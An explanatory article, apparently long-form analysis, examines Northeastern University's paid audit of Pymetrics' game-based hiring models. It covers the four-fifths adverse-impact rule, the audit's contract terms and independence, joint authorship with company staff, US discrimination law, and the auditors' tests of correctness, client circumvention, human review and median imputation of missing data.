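# The 2021 Northeastern Audit of Pymetrics: "Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms"

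## The Pymetrics screening system and the four-fifths rule

Pymetrics is an American company, founded in 2013, that screens job applicants for employers. Applicants play short computer games, and a machine-learning model compares their play with that of people who already do the job well. In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University (Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove, Avijit Ghosh and Shan Jiang) audited the product. Pymetrics paid for the audit and gave them access to the source code and data. They checked whether the company's models met the four-fifths rule, a numerical test from US employment regulation, as the company claimed. They concluded that Pymetrics passed, subject to stated limits on what they had examined.

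Two documents describe the work. The Northeastern team alone wrote the audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and four of its eight authors worked for Pymetrics. At the company's request, the auditors redacted the report's section on model training and referred readers to the FAccT paper for a version without trade secrets. Pymetrics staff contributed to that paper's background material, so the public account of the training process comes partly from the company.

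### From job analysis to three tiers

For each new client, a Pymetrics job analyst first surveys the employer about the role's job description, its seniority, and how the employer measures good performance. The client then asks current employees in that role to play the games and gives Pymetrics its performance data on them. A Pymetrics data scientist uses the game results and performance data to train a model, tests it for accuracy and fairness, and puts it into use. Applicants play the same games, and the model scores them by how closely they resemble the client's high performers. The client receives information about the high scorers and may apply further filters, such as résumé screening, before interviewing anyone.

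Pymetrics adapted its twelve core games from peer-reviewed psychological studies. Nobody wins or loses the games; the software records how a person plays and turns the record into numbers, which Pymetrics calls traits and most machine-learning researchers call features. InfoQ (2018) gave memory and attitude to risk as examples and reported 80 traits, but the code that the auditors saw two years later used 64, including 13 from one game, Balloons. People can play in a web browser or a mobile app, in more than 20 languages, with adjustments for colour-blindness and dyslexia.

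Pymetrics typically rates applicants "Highly Recommended" if they score at or above the 70th percentile, "Recommended" if they score between the 50th and the 70th, and "Not Recommended" if they score below the 50th. Clients can set their own boundaries.

Once a model is in use, Pymetrics tracks the job performance of the people hired and repeats its fairness test on the real applicants, a step it calls back-testing. The company says it withdraws any model that fails this test and trains a replacement.

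### The three datasets

Each client engagement uses three sets of game data.

| Dataset | Whose game data | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In group | The client's high-performing employees in the role | Typically 50–100 players | Training |
| Out group | Past players, sampled to resemble the likely applicants | A sample from a database of over 2 million players | Training, as the comparison |
| Bias group | Past players who stated their gender and race or ethnicity | Typically over 10,000 players | Fairness testing |

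The demographic information comes from an optional survey at the end of the games. Pymetrics says over 75% of players complete it. For the bias group, the company draws on a pool of more than 600,000 players who did, matches them to the engagement by language and platform and sometimes by region, and aims for equal proportions from each protected group. In the one engagement for which the auditors received full data, the bias group had 10,786 players.

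The in group is very small for a machine learning dataset, and it usually comes without demographic labels, since an employer may not want to disclose the race or gender of its staff. Some methods of making a model fair adjust the training data or the training procedure, which requires knowing each person's demographic group. Pymetrics instead trains the model first, then tests it on different people whose demographics the company knows.

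### Cleaning the data

Before training, the data scientist prepares the game data in five steps, as Wilson and colleagues set them out in the FAccT paper:

1. Correct for platform. Some games draw out different behaviour on a phone than in a browser, so the data may need rescaling.
2. Drop players who are missing more than two of the twelve games.
3. Pull extreme values back to the edge of an acceptable range, which usually lies several standard deviations from the mean.
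4. Fill in the values that are still missing (imputation). The default is the median for that feature.
5. Rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one.

In step 4, the software replaces each missing feature value with the median. For example, if a player loses the connection halfway through a game that yields ten features and six stay blank, the player will look entirely typical on those six. This is harmless if missing values are spread evenly across the population and everyone plays in roughly the same way. But if one demographic group has more missing values or plays differently, the median may misrepresent its members. The auditors spent much of their statistical effort on this possibility.

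### Training a model and searching for a fair one

The model is a support vector machine, a standard method from the 1990s. It represents each player as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The algorithm searches for a boundary that separates the in group from the out group, with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest points. A new applicant's score depends on which side of the boundary the applicant falls on and how far from it.

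The out group consists of past players whose ability to do this job is unknown, and some would surely be good at it. The audit report mentions a "biased SVM" (support vector machine) among Pymetrics' custom code modules. In machine learning, that name usually means a variant designed for this situation, which penalises mistakes on known positive examples more heavily than mistakes on unlabelled ones. "Biased" here does not refer to discrimination. Wilson and colleagues considered a support vector machine a reasonable choice given the small, known set of features and very little labelled data.

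A model that scores applicants by their resemblance to a client's current high performers can also reproduce the make-up of the client's current workforce. If most of those employees are men, and men and women play some of the games differently, the model will favour men even though it has no information about anyone's gender. Pymetrics addresses this by varying which features the model uses. Leaving out a feature on which groups differ tends to narrow the gap in their scores, though it may also make the model less accurate.

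With 64 features there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible subsets, far too many to try. Pymetrics therefore uses a beam search, which builds up candidates step by step and keeps only a limited number of the best ones at each step. The search selects for both accuracy and fairness. To measure fairness, the code applies each candidate model to the bias group and compares the pass rates of the demographic groups. In the fully documented engagement, the model that Pymetrics' data scientists chose used 44 of the 64 features.

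People intervene at several points. Before training, the software shows the data scientist how each trait correlates with demographics, and the data scientist can remove traits. After the search, it presents the top models that meet minimum standards of accuracy and pass the fairness test, and the data scientist may adjust the leading one. If models are equally valid, company policy is to choose the one with the least estimated bias. If no model qualifies, the job analyst asks the client to reconsider the definition of the role or the choice of high performers. If that doesn't produce a qualifying model, Pymetrics doesn't deploy one.

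Both documents describe a single bias group per engagement, which apparently guides the search and also supplies the final test. A search that tries many feature sets against one sample will partly select sets that look fair in that sample by chance, so the figures for real applicants will likely be a little worse. With 10,000 players the effect is probably modest, and back-testing is meant to catch cases where it is larger.

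### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two forms of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Machine learning practitioners often interpret this as a ban on using protected traits as model inputs. Disparate impact means using a procedure that appears neutral but whose outcomes differ substantially between groups. The audit report gives an example from lending, where US banks that considered an applicant's postal code could shut out minority borrowers without asking about race.

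Keeping demographic data out of the training set deals with disparate treatment, at least on this reading of it. Disparate impact requires a measurement of outcomes, and for that Pymetrics turned to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies issued in 1978. Among them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. Take the rate at which each group passes a selection procedure, find the group with the highest rate, and compare the others with it. A group whose rate is below 80% of the highest is evidence of "adverse impact". Pymetrics condenses the comparison into one number, the impact ratio, which it also calls the minimum bias ratio:

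**impact ratio = pass rate of the lowest-passing group ÷ pass rate of the highest-passing group**

Pymetrics calculates the ratio once for gender and once for race or ethnicity, and wants each to be at least 0.8. The gender categories are male and female, and the racial and ethnic categories are Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, and two or more races. The racial and ethnic categories differ slightly from the list in the Guidelines, which includes American Indians and has no category for people of more than one race.

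The EEOC calls the 80% line a "rule of thumb", according to the legal commentary site JD Supra, and meeting it does not guarantee an employer protection from liability. Under the regulation as published by the EEOC (2024), a ratio under four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact and a higher one generally will not. But a smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer whose procedure has adverse impact can ordinarily defend it by showing that the procedure is valid, for instance that it predicts job performance. The agencies also look first at the whole selection process, of which a screening model is only one stage, so a good ratio for the model does not guarantee a good ratio among the people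 hired.

*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, a 2004 scholarly analysis, credits the rule with "intuitive appeal" but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. Pymetrics had to deal with a practical ambiguity because the rule depends on pass rates, and a model that scores everyone has no pass rate until someone picks a cut-off.

The choice of cut-off can change the result, as a hypothetical example shows. If 52% of group A and 47% of group B pass at the 50th percentile, the impact ratio is 47 ÷ 52, or 0.90, and the model meets the four-fifths rule. If the cut-off moves to the 70th percentile, where 33% of group A and 25% of group B pass, the ratio is 25 ÷ 33, or 0.76, and the same model fails, even though everyone's scores are unchanged. The rule tends to be harder to satisfy at higher cut-offs. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread but different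 averages, the ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises.

The example also shows why the rule is not enough on its own. With 5,000 people in each group, the five-point gap at the lower cut-off would be about five standard errors wide. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, yet the ratio of 0.90 passes comfortably. Pymetrics' written procedure calls for significance tests alongside the ratio (chi-square and Fisher's exact test, at the usual 5% level). It also excludes any demographic group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

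### The claim under audit

Pymetrics considers the impact ratio at the 70th percentile when it searches for fair feature sets, then tests the finished model at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. As Wilson and colleagues framed it for the audit, Pymetrics claimed that every model it deploys has an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at both cut-offs. This claim covers the bias group before deployment, not later applicants or a client that uses a different cut-off, such as the 90th percentile.

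In 2018 Pymetrics released audit-AI, a free Python library that computes the four-fifths ratio and runs significance tests. Its documentation works through an example of four groups of 1,000 people whose pass rates range from 24% to 27%, for a ratio of 0.889. Lewis Baker, then the company's lead data scientist and later an author of the FAccT paper, said in VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool* that the library could take the output of "virtually any machine learning technique". Anyone could therefore check the arithmetic, but the code that built the models stayed private. Without it, an outsider could not tell whether Pymetrics applied the test to every model, or whether a model that failed could still reach a client.

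## Setting up the audit: contract, payment, access and independence

Pymetrics had no duty to show its private code to anyone, so Wilson and colleagues carried out what they call a cooperative audit, in which outsiders examine a system using privileged access that a willing company gives them. They distinguish it from two kinds of audit that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors defined in 2020. In an internal audit, a company's own employees examine the system, while in an external audit, experts with no connection to the company do so without special access, for example by sending queries to a public interface. The Northeastern audit fitted neither definition because the team were outsiders who could read the code.

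The Pymetrics audit resembles a code audit, one of five designs for auditing algorithms that Christian Sandvig and co-authors described in 2014. In a code audit, the auditor reads a system's source code. Sandvig assumed that the code would be public, so that an auditor could work without the company's knowledge, as researchers do in classic audit studies. Pymetrics, by contrast, knew about the audit, paid for it, supplied the material and hosted the computer that the auditors used. The auditors tried to limit the company's influence through written terms, which they published.

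### The fee

Northeastern University and Pymetrics signed a sponsored research agreement in March 2020. It gave Christo Wilson, the principal investigator, sole control over how the work was done. Kelly Trindel, who later co-authored the FAccT paper, represented Pymetrics. The company agreed to pay $104,465 in three instalments.

| Date in 2020 | Event under the contract |
|---|---|
| Signing, in March | First instalment, $34,821.68 |
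| 26 March | Start of the project |
| 30 April | Second instalment, $34,821.66 |
| 31 July | Completion date |
| 1 August | Deadline for deleting Pymetrics' data |
| 30 August | Deadline for the third instalment, $34,821.66 |
| 29 September | Deadline for the final report |

In the summary of the audit report, Wilson and colleagues describe all payments as "made up-front and not contingent upon performance". "Up-front" is wrong for the last third of the money, which was due after the work ended, and the body of the report describes payment in instalments. More importantly, they say all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so Pymetrics could not withhold the fee after seeing a bad result. The contract allowed this order but did not guarantee it. Anyone copying the arrangement would do better to require it in the contract.

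Either side could also end the agreement on 90 days' notice. This gave Pymetrics little leverage in a four-month project, because any notice given after 2 May would have expired after the completion date.

The auditors considered working unpaid but decided that this would set a bad precedent, because academics and journalists without independent means could not do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective. Auditing is also skilled work, and the auditors did not want to exploit the graduate students who did some of it. After consulting other academics, they accepted the money as a grant to the university, which they say added institutional oversight. The grant structure probably matters less than the timing, since the university earmarked the money for the audit team anyway.

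These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they do not show that the audited company should pay them. Wilson and colleagues accept that payment raises "legitimate concerns" about their objectivity, and they mention government and foundation grants as neutral alternatives. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise third-party audits, points to a "clear precedent" in other industries for auditors compromised because the audited party selected, paid or employed them. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) cite reviews of clinical trials, which have found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company. The trials can be methodologically sound, because the bias enters through selective publication and interpretation. The relevant protection against that risk is the terms on publication, not early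 payment.

### Publication

Pymetrics could read any proposed publication 30 days before submission, or five days before for an abstract. It could ask the university to remove proprietary information, and it could delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent. It could not edit the text or restrict publication in any other way. The university kept final editorial control of the audit report, and Pymetrics could share the report only in full and unedited.

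If the findings were negative, Pymetrics could start fixing the problem during the 30 days and have its efforts recorded in the publication. Wilson and colleagues modelled this on responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and waits before announcing it. The comparison only partly holds, because that wait protects users from attackers, whereas early news of an unfair hiring model would mostly help applicants, so delaying it protects the company. But 30 days is short, and the clause let Pymetrics add its remedy to the publication, not remove the fault.

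Young and colleagues doubt that the FAccT paper would have existed if the results had been unfavourable to Pymetrics. They may be right that a paper with Pymetrics co-authors would not have appeared, but the university had the right to publish unfavourable results by itself. Because the audit was favourable, that right was never tested.

### Re-checking the work

The university had to delete all of Pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the completion date, two months before the final report was due. The auditors' access to the company's systems ended with the agreement. Both published documents contain company figures that run to October 2020, so if the parties kept to the schedule, the auditors finished writing when they could no longer rerun an analysis.

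Deletion has an obvious justification, since the data recorded the gameplay, gender and race of thousands of people, though not their names. The contract also barred the team from using the data or proprietary information for any other project, including a continuation of the same one outside the agreement. The confidentiality section lapsed in 2023, three years after signing, but by then the university should have had no data left to release.

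Wilson also had to sign a non-compete agreement before he could see the code and data. He promised not to take a job with any competitor of Pymetrics, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the page where Northeastern University publishes the audit's paperwork. That restriction matters little to a tenured academic, but a specialist who hoped to work in the hiring industry might refuse it, so fewer people could repeat the audit on the same terms.

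Section 3.2 of the audit report is redacted, so readers depend on the FAccT paper's account of model training, which is enough to understand the process but not to rebuild it. For instance, neither document gives the number of candidate models the beam search keeps at each step or the minimum accuracy a model must reach. The auditors' own code, which the audit report lists among the items they owed to Pymetrics, is not among the materials on the university's page.

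An outsider can therefore read the contract, follow the reasoning and check the published tables for consistency, but cannot repeat any of the measurements without a new agreement with Pymetrics.

### Eight notebooks and a borrowed computer

The auditors began with a day of briefings from Pymetrics staff, held remotely because of the pandemic. They also received internal manuals that the company normally shows to prospective clients under a non-disclosure agreement. The main material was the source code, most visibly in the form of Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, its output and written notes. A Pymetrics data scientist fills in a copy of a standard notebook for each client. The auditors received eight:

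- One was the blank template.
- Six came from recent engagements, without the data. Pymetrics picked five of them at random from the previous six months. The sixth was from a client who had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test.
- One came from a completed engagement and included the datasets used to train and test the model. The auditors spent most of their time on this one.

Pymetrics made the random selection itself, and neither document describes a check on it. The auditors also don't explain who chose the complete engagement, or how. The work plan attached to the contract refers only to "a sample model" for which Pymetrics would supply the material. The lack of explanation is a weakness because the statistical tests depend on that one engagement.

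Five random notebooks are also a small sample for a company with more than 600 active engagements that year. If one engagement in five departed from the template, a random sample of five would miss every departure about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The small sample matters less for the underlying code modules, which Pymetrics says are generally the same for every client.

Pymetrics set up and paid for a virtual machine, in effect a rented computer in Amazon's cloud, to hold all of this material. The auditors agreed to do all their analysis there to prevent leaks. The machine had too little memory for them to test larger versions of some methods for filling in missing data. Neither document addresses whether Pymetrics could have looked at the auditors' working files, which were also on the machine.

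Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they took it on good faith that the documents, code and data they received were the ones Pymetrics used. As a partial check, they watched a Pymetrics data scientist train, test and deploy a model after they had completed their analysis. Their audit report concludes that the notebooks "are the same as what pymetrics uses in production", while the joint paper calls them "representative" of it. The evidence better supports "representative", because a demonstration arranged by the company shows that its staff can follow the procedure but doesn't establish that they do so for every client. An auditor who wanted to rely less on good faith could sample engagements from a complete client list, or compare the code with the company's history of changes to it.

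### What Pymetrics knew about the tests

Auditors generally try to keep the subject from knowing the tests in advance. Wilson and colleagues write that before the work started, Pymetrics knew that the audit was happening, that it would cover the training and testing of models, and that the auditors might use "fake" or synthetic data. During the work, the auditors asked only general questions and did not explain why they needed technical help or extra datasets.

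The work plan is more specific. It provides for experiments with synthetic in-groups, such as groups of 100% or 90% white men, which the auditors could assemble from Pymetrics' own labelled players. Pymetrics therefore knew from March what one of the tests was for and roughly what the data would look like. The auditors later ran a test of this kind, over-sampling players from groups such as white men, and did not get an unfair model past the checks.

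The advance notice probably had little effect on that result. Pymetrics's main claim for its process is that it can cope with a client whose best employees are mostly white men, so the company would have expected the test anyway. To cheat, Pymetrics would have had to plant special code where the auditors were reading by hand. The study of missing data, which made up most of the statistical work, does not appear in the work plan.

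Still, the paper overstates the secrecy, and someone who read only the paper would misunderstand what Pymetrics had been told. Secrecy is also less useful in a code audit than in other kinds, because a company that has handed over its code can't then behave better under observation. It could mislead the auditors earlier, when it decides which code to hand over.

### Joint authorship

The contract required only the audit report. Afterwards the two sides agreed to write the FAccT paper together, with Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, as last author. Young and colleagues point out that in computer science the last author is often a senior or supervising one. According to a footnote in the paper, Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion, but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results".

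Young and colleagues argue that the joint authorship calls the paper's editorial independence into question, no matter how open the authors were about it. They add that Wilson was on the conference's Executive Committee when the paper was accepted, and that in 2021 the conference did not require authors to disclose funding during review. Reviewers did not see authors' names, so they may not have known that half of the authors worked for the company.

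The reviewers probably did know about the payment, though. The published paper still says "Major University" instead of Northeastern in the passages on the contract and payment, which looks like a leftover from the anonymised version they would have read. The conference introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022. Young and colleagues disclose a social relationship with the founder of Parity, a competitor of Pymetrics.

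The Northeastern team wrote the audit report alone, so readers can compare it with the joint paper. The overall verdict is the same in both. But in the audit report, one of the alternative models the auditors trained was fairer than Pymetrics' own at a strict cut-off, though it missed more of the high performers. In the joint paper, they write that they found no alternative that outperformed the original on fairness or predictive performance, and they omit the results "for brevity". In the audit report, they also warn that the four-fifths rule may put regulatory compliance above the interests of job seekers, but the corresponding sentence in the paper doesn't mention job seekers. Both changes favour Pymetrics, though conference page limits may explain them and there is no evidence that the company asked for either. The audit report is the better source wherever the two differ.

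### An audit or "a consulting gig"

In HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, Ryan Carrier called the reports on Pymetrics and its competitor HireVue "a consulting gig" rather than audits. Carrier is executive director of ForHumanity, which offers a certification course in AI auditing. He thinks a real audit has independent standards, certified practitioners and "no feedback loop" to the company.

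The Pymetrics audit fails the last condition because the work plan promised the company suggestions for improvement and a meeting about the key findings. It partly meets the condition on standards, since the four-fifths rule came from regulators, but no accepted standard existed for how to audit against it. Wilson made a similar point to HR Brew, attributing the variety among audits to the lack of "a sustained ecosystem" to support and direct them. Hardly anyone could have met the certification condition in 2020, and Carrier's organisation has an interest in certification. His objection is strongest as a warning about what the word "audit" suggests to people who know it from finance.

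*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, uses a less drastic classification. Internal teams perform first-party audits, contractors perform second-party audits, and third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the company they examine. The survey gives the Pymetrics audit as an example of second-party work, which is consistent with the contract's description of the university as an "independent contractor". Pymetrics nevertheless advertised a "third-party audit", and many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter. The company was already using the label while the audit was under way. Young and colleagues cite a blog post by Trindel, dated 13 May 2020, with "Third-Party Auditing" in its title.

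Second-party auditors do not necessarily get more access or publish more than other auditors. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of second-party auditors lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of third-party auditors. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only four linked to any results. The Northeastern team had good access and published its results.

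A second-party audit of HireVue, also from 2020, took a different approach. HireVue scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, conducted the audit. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the consultants read HireVue's documents and asked people affected by the system how it could fail. They interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They did not examine the code, and according to HR Brew, HireVue's own scientists supplied the analyses that ORCAA requested.

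Interviewees raised concerns that a code review would probably have missed, such as how the system treats regional accents and what happens to candidates who opt out. Analysis prompted by the audit also showed that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which HireVue's software set aside for human review instead of scoring. The Northeastern team reported no interviews with applicants or their representatives. But it tested Pymetrics' claims directly, whereas ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of which fixes it had made.

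## The five checks and what each found

Wilson and colleagues broke Pymetrics' claim into five questions. They answered three by reading the code and trying to misuse it, and a fourth by looking at how staff approve a model. The last question, about missing data, needed experiments, which produced nearly all the numbers in the audit.

### Correctness

The auditors asked whether the code calculates the impact ratio as Pymetrics' manuals describe, and does so for all seven groups: men, women, and the five racial and ethnic categories. They manually reviewed the notebooks and their supporting modules, including the beam search, and found no errors. According to Wilson and colleagues, the notebook also shows the data scientist the fairness figures several times during a run. The notebooks used the code consistently, except for the one customised for a client.

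The finding that the code computes the four-fifths ratio correctly is probably the audit's firmest result, since the ratio is simple arithmetic and a careful reader can confirm it. But Pymetrics' written procedure also calls for significance tests, and neither document mentions whether the code runs them. The auditors also don't explain what happens to a model that meets the four-fifths rule but shows a statistically significant gap. The audit report lists minimum levels of predictive performance and the four-fifths rule as the conditions a candidate model must meet, so the finding of correctness applies only to the ratio.

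### Direct discrimination

The auditors next checked whether the models take demographic data as an input and found that they do not. Each model learns only from data on the in group and the out group, which does not include gender, race or obvious stand-ins such as postal codes.

The bias group's demographic labels still shape the model because they guide the beam search. The data scientist also sees how traits correlate with demographics and may remove those that Wilson and colleagues call "obviously biased". The summary of their audit report is therefore too narrow when it describes demographic data as used only for testing after training. An applicant's own race is never used in their score, but racial patterns among past players affect which parts of every applicant's play are scored.

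Legal scholars disagree about whether US law would treat this as disparate treatment. Much of the argument concerns *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because white candidates had done better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit.

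Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, reads the decision narrowly. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), she argues that the city broke the law by taking promotions away from identifiable people who had prepared for the exam under announced rules. The majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Kim concludes that employers may audit an algorithm and revise it for future applicants. She cites a 2013 appeals court decision against a white Buffalo police officer who had objected to a new promotion exam. The court held that Buffalo could lawfully adopt the exam even if it partly wanted more racially balanced results.

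Pymetrics fits this reading well, because it chooses the features before any applicant for the job plays the games, and no applicant loses a place they had already earned.

Other scholars see more legal risk. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect that the law will probably treat fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", which courts have increasingly restricted. They are concerned partly about case law against giving race a formal numerical weight, but Pymetrics' models give it none. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers a bolder design that uses each applicant's race to offset a disparate impact, and finds no clear answer on whether it is legal. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) objects to the affirmative action label because it implies that the algorithm was neutral before anyone corrected it.

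The legal risk has grown since the audit. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, imagine an employer who finds a racial gap in a screening model's results and switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. That is close to what the beam search does before deployment. They warn that a court could view the switch as discrimination under the reasoning of *Ricci*, and that an April 2026 voting rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, supports the same view.

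Justice Department lawyers told the EEOC in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, dropping a game feature to narrow a racial gap would be unlawful. The lawyers also said that the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Banks and colleagues point out that the opinion does not bind courts. But it can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

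It also weakens a justification in the FAccT paper. Wilson and colleagues wrote that Pymetrics may choose a less accurate model to meet a fairness standard set by regulation, but that doing so to meet any other standard could invite a legal dispute. If the Guidelines were no longer in force, the four-fifths rule would become one of those other standards.

### Circumvention by a client

The auditors then tried to get an unfair model past the test. They imagined an attacker who is a client, wants to keep hiring the same sort of people, and fully controls the in group's size and gameplay. Such a client might send only white men to play the games, or have one employee play fifty times and invent performance records for fifty people. Wilson and colleagues call this attacker "unrealistically strong", since a real client would have to coach people to play in very specific ways, or write software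 to imitate them, and would also have to deceive the Pymetrics job analyst.

Some of the fake in-groups were too small or had very unbalanced gameplay, which made the search fail outright. Others were subtler and included extra players from particular groups, such as white men. For these, the search either found a model that met the four-fifths rule or found none, in which case the process could not continue. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks.

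The attacks failed because the client supplies the training data but does not control the data used to test the model. A skewed in-group can produce a skewed model, but that model is then tested on a bias group made up of other people, and every path through the notebook's code runs that test.

The auditors do not report how many datasets they tried or what impact ratios the models that passed the fairness test had. If a client's skewed data lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.81, the client would have achieved part of its aim, but the auditors would have recorded a failed attack. Instead of forging data, a client could also ask Pymetrics to customise the fairness test, which the company does for some clients, and the auditors' verdict excludes customised models.

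### Human safeguards

A data scientist at Pymetrics can train a model, skip the fairness test and upload the model to production. The notebook does not prevent this, and the servers do not repeat the test, because the company assumes its data scientists are trustworthy.

This is consistent with the failed attacks, because the client in those experiments could change the data but not how Pymetrics ran the code. A Jupyter notebook lets its user run each block separately, so the employee who runs the code can skip the block that contains the test. The claim that "every path leads to the test" is true only if the employee runs the notebook as written.

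Pymetrics relies on people to catch such omissions. After finishing a model, the data scientist completes a checklist of more than 100 questions, covering where the data came from, which games it includes, whether the search met the minimum standards, and how often each demographic group passed. They must copy the important figures into it and explain in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviews the checklist and the notebook before release, so deliberately releasing a biased model would take two people. Wilson and colleagues compare the procedure to code review in software development and consider it "a reasonable level of assurance" against negligence and malicious insiders.

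That judgement is about the procedure's design. The auditors do not report reading any completed checklists or finding out how often a reviewer had sent a model back. They also assumed that the threat came from a client wanting Pymetrics to approve its biased hiring, but two reviewers with the same employer offer less protection if the pressure comes from their own management.

According to the audit report, programming such restrictions would be "extremely difficult and perhaps impossible" because data scientists need freedom while building a model. This may be true of the notebook, but it is less clear why it would be true of the servers, which could score each uploaded model on labelled players from Pymetrics' own database and reject any with a ratio below 0.8.

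### Assumptions about missing data

Finally, the auditors checked whether preparing the data could make the fairness test misleading. They focused on imputation, which fills gaps in the data with the median, because Pymetrics cannot skip it and it might affect some groups more than others. They did not test the correction for phones and browsers or the trimming of extreme values, although either could also affect groups unequally.

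**Who has missing data.** The auditors began with the bias group from the one complete engagement. About a quarter of its 10,786 players lacked at least one value. In the two games the audit report charts, roughly 80% of players had complete data, and most of the rest lacked all or most of the features. Black players tended to have more missing data than others, and their pattern of missing features differed from every other racial or ethnic group's at the 0.1% significance level. The difference between men and women reached only the 5% level. Even small differences can be significant in samples this large, and the auditors do not report the average amount of missing data for each group.

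**Whether groups play differently.** The auditors also compared the feature values with two rank-based tests, because almost none of the data followed a bell curve. Both counts below are adjusted for the many comparisons.

| Comparison | Significant on the Mann–Whitney test | Significant on the Kruskal–Wallis test |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 64 features | 19 (29.7%) | 30 (46.9%) |
| Pairs of racial or ethnic groups, 640 comparisons | 112 (17.5%) | 214 (33.4%) |

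The gap between the columns is odd because the two tests are almost the same calculation when there are only two groups. A likely explanation is that the auditors ran the Mann–Whitney test in only one direction, so it missed differences in the other. The results for missing features fit this explanation, since Asian and Black players differed overwhelmingly on one test and not at all on the other. If this explanation is right, the higher counts are the better ones.

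The median may be a poor substitute for missing values, because Black players have more values filled in than others do, and the median describes a typical player from the whole population.

**Which method fills gaps best.** The auditors compared the median with six alternatives from a standard Python library. Three were versions of nearest-neighbour matching, which fills a gap using the most similar players. The others were a form of regression (Bayesian ridge), a decision tree, and "extra trees", which averages several randomised trees. The procedure was as follows:

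1. Keep only the 8,120 players with complete data.
2. Delete between 10% and 50% of the values of each feature at random.
3. Fill the gaps with one of the seven methods.
4. Test whether the filled-in data differ significantly from the original, feature by feature, first for all players and then within each of the seven demographic groups.

The decision tree did best, producing data that were very hard to tell from the original even within groups. The median did worst.

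The experiment probably makes the alternatives to the median look better than they would in practice. Real gaps come in blocks, since a player who abandons a game loses many of its features at once. Random deletion usually leaves some features from the same game in place, and the more complex methods can use them to guess the rest. A method can also do well on the statistical test if its errors balance out across players, even if its guesses for individual players are poor. And the experiment used only complete records, which exclude the players whose data were actually missing.

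A poor method of filling gaps in the data matters here only if it changes the impact ratio. The auditors retested the model Pymetrics had chosen for the client on seven versions of the bias group, each with its gaps filled by a different method. The model met the four-fifths rule with every method at all cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, including the 50th and 70th percentiles that Pymetrics uses. The ratios varied little below the 90th percentile.

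This experiment, the most important of the data experiments, supports the auditors' conclusion that median imputation did not hide an unfair model. It cannot rule out an error shared by all seven methods. If people who abandon a game would have played it differently from similar people who finish, no method that learns from the finishers will detect the difference.

**Whether another method gives a better model.** Finally, the auditors filled the gaps in the out group with each alternative method and ran the search again. From each search, they picked the model closest to the original in predictive performance. In the table, precision is the share of selected players who are high performers, and recall is the share of high performers who are selected.

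| Method of filling gaps | Features used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (Pymetrics' model) | 44 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Extra trees | 45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 45 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 45 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours, regression | 44 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours, equal weights | 53 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
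| Nearest neighbours, weighted by distance | 56 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

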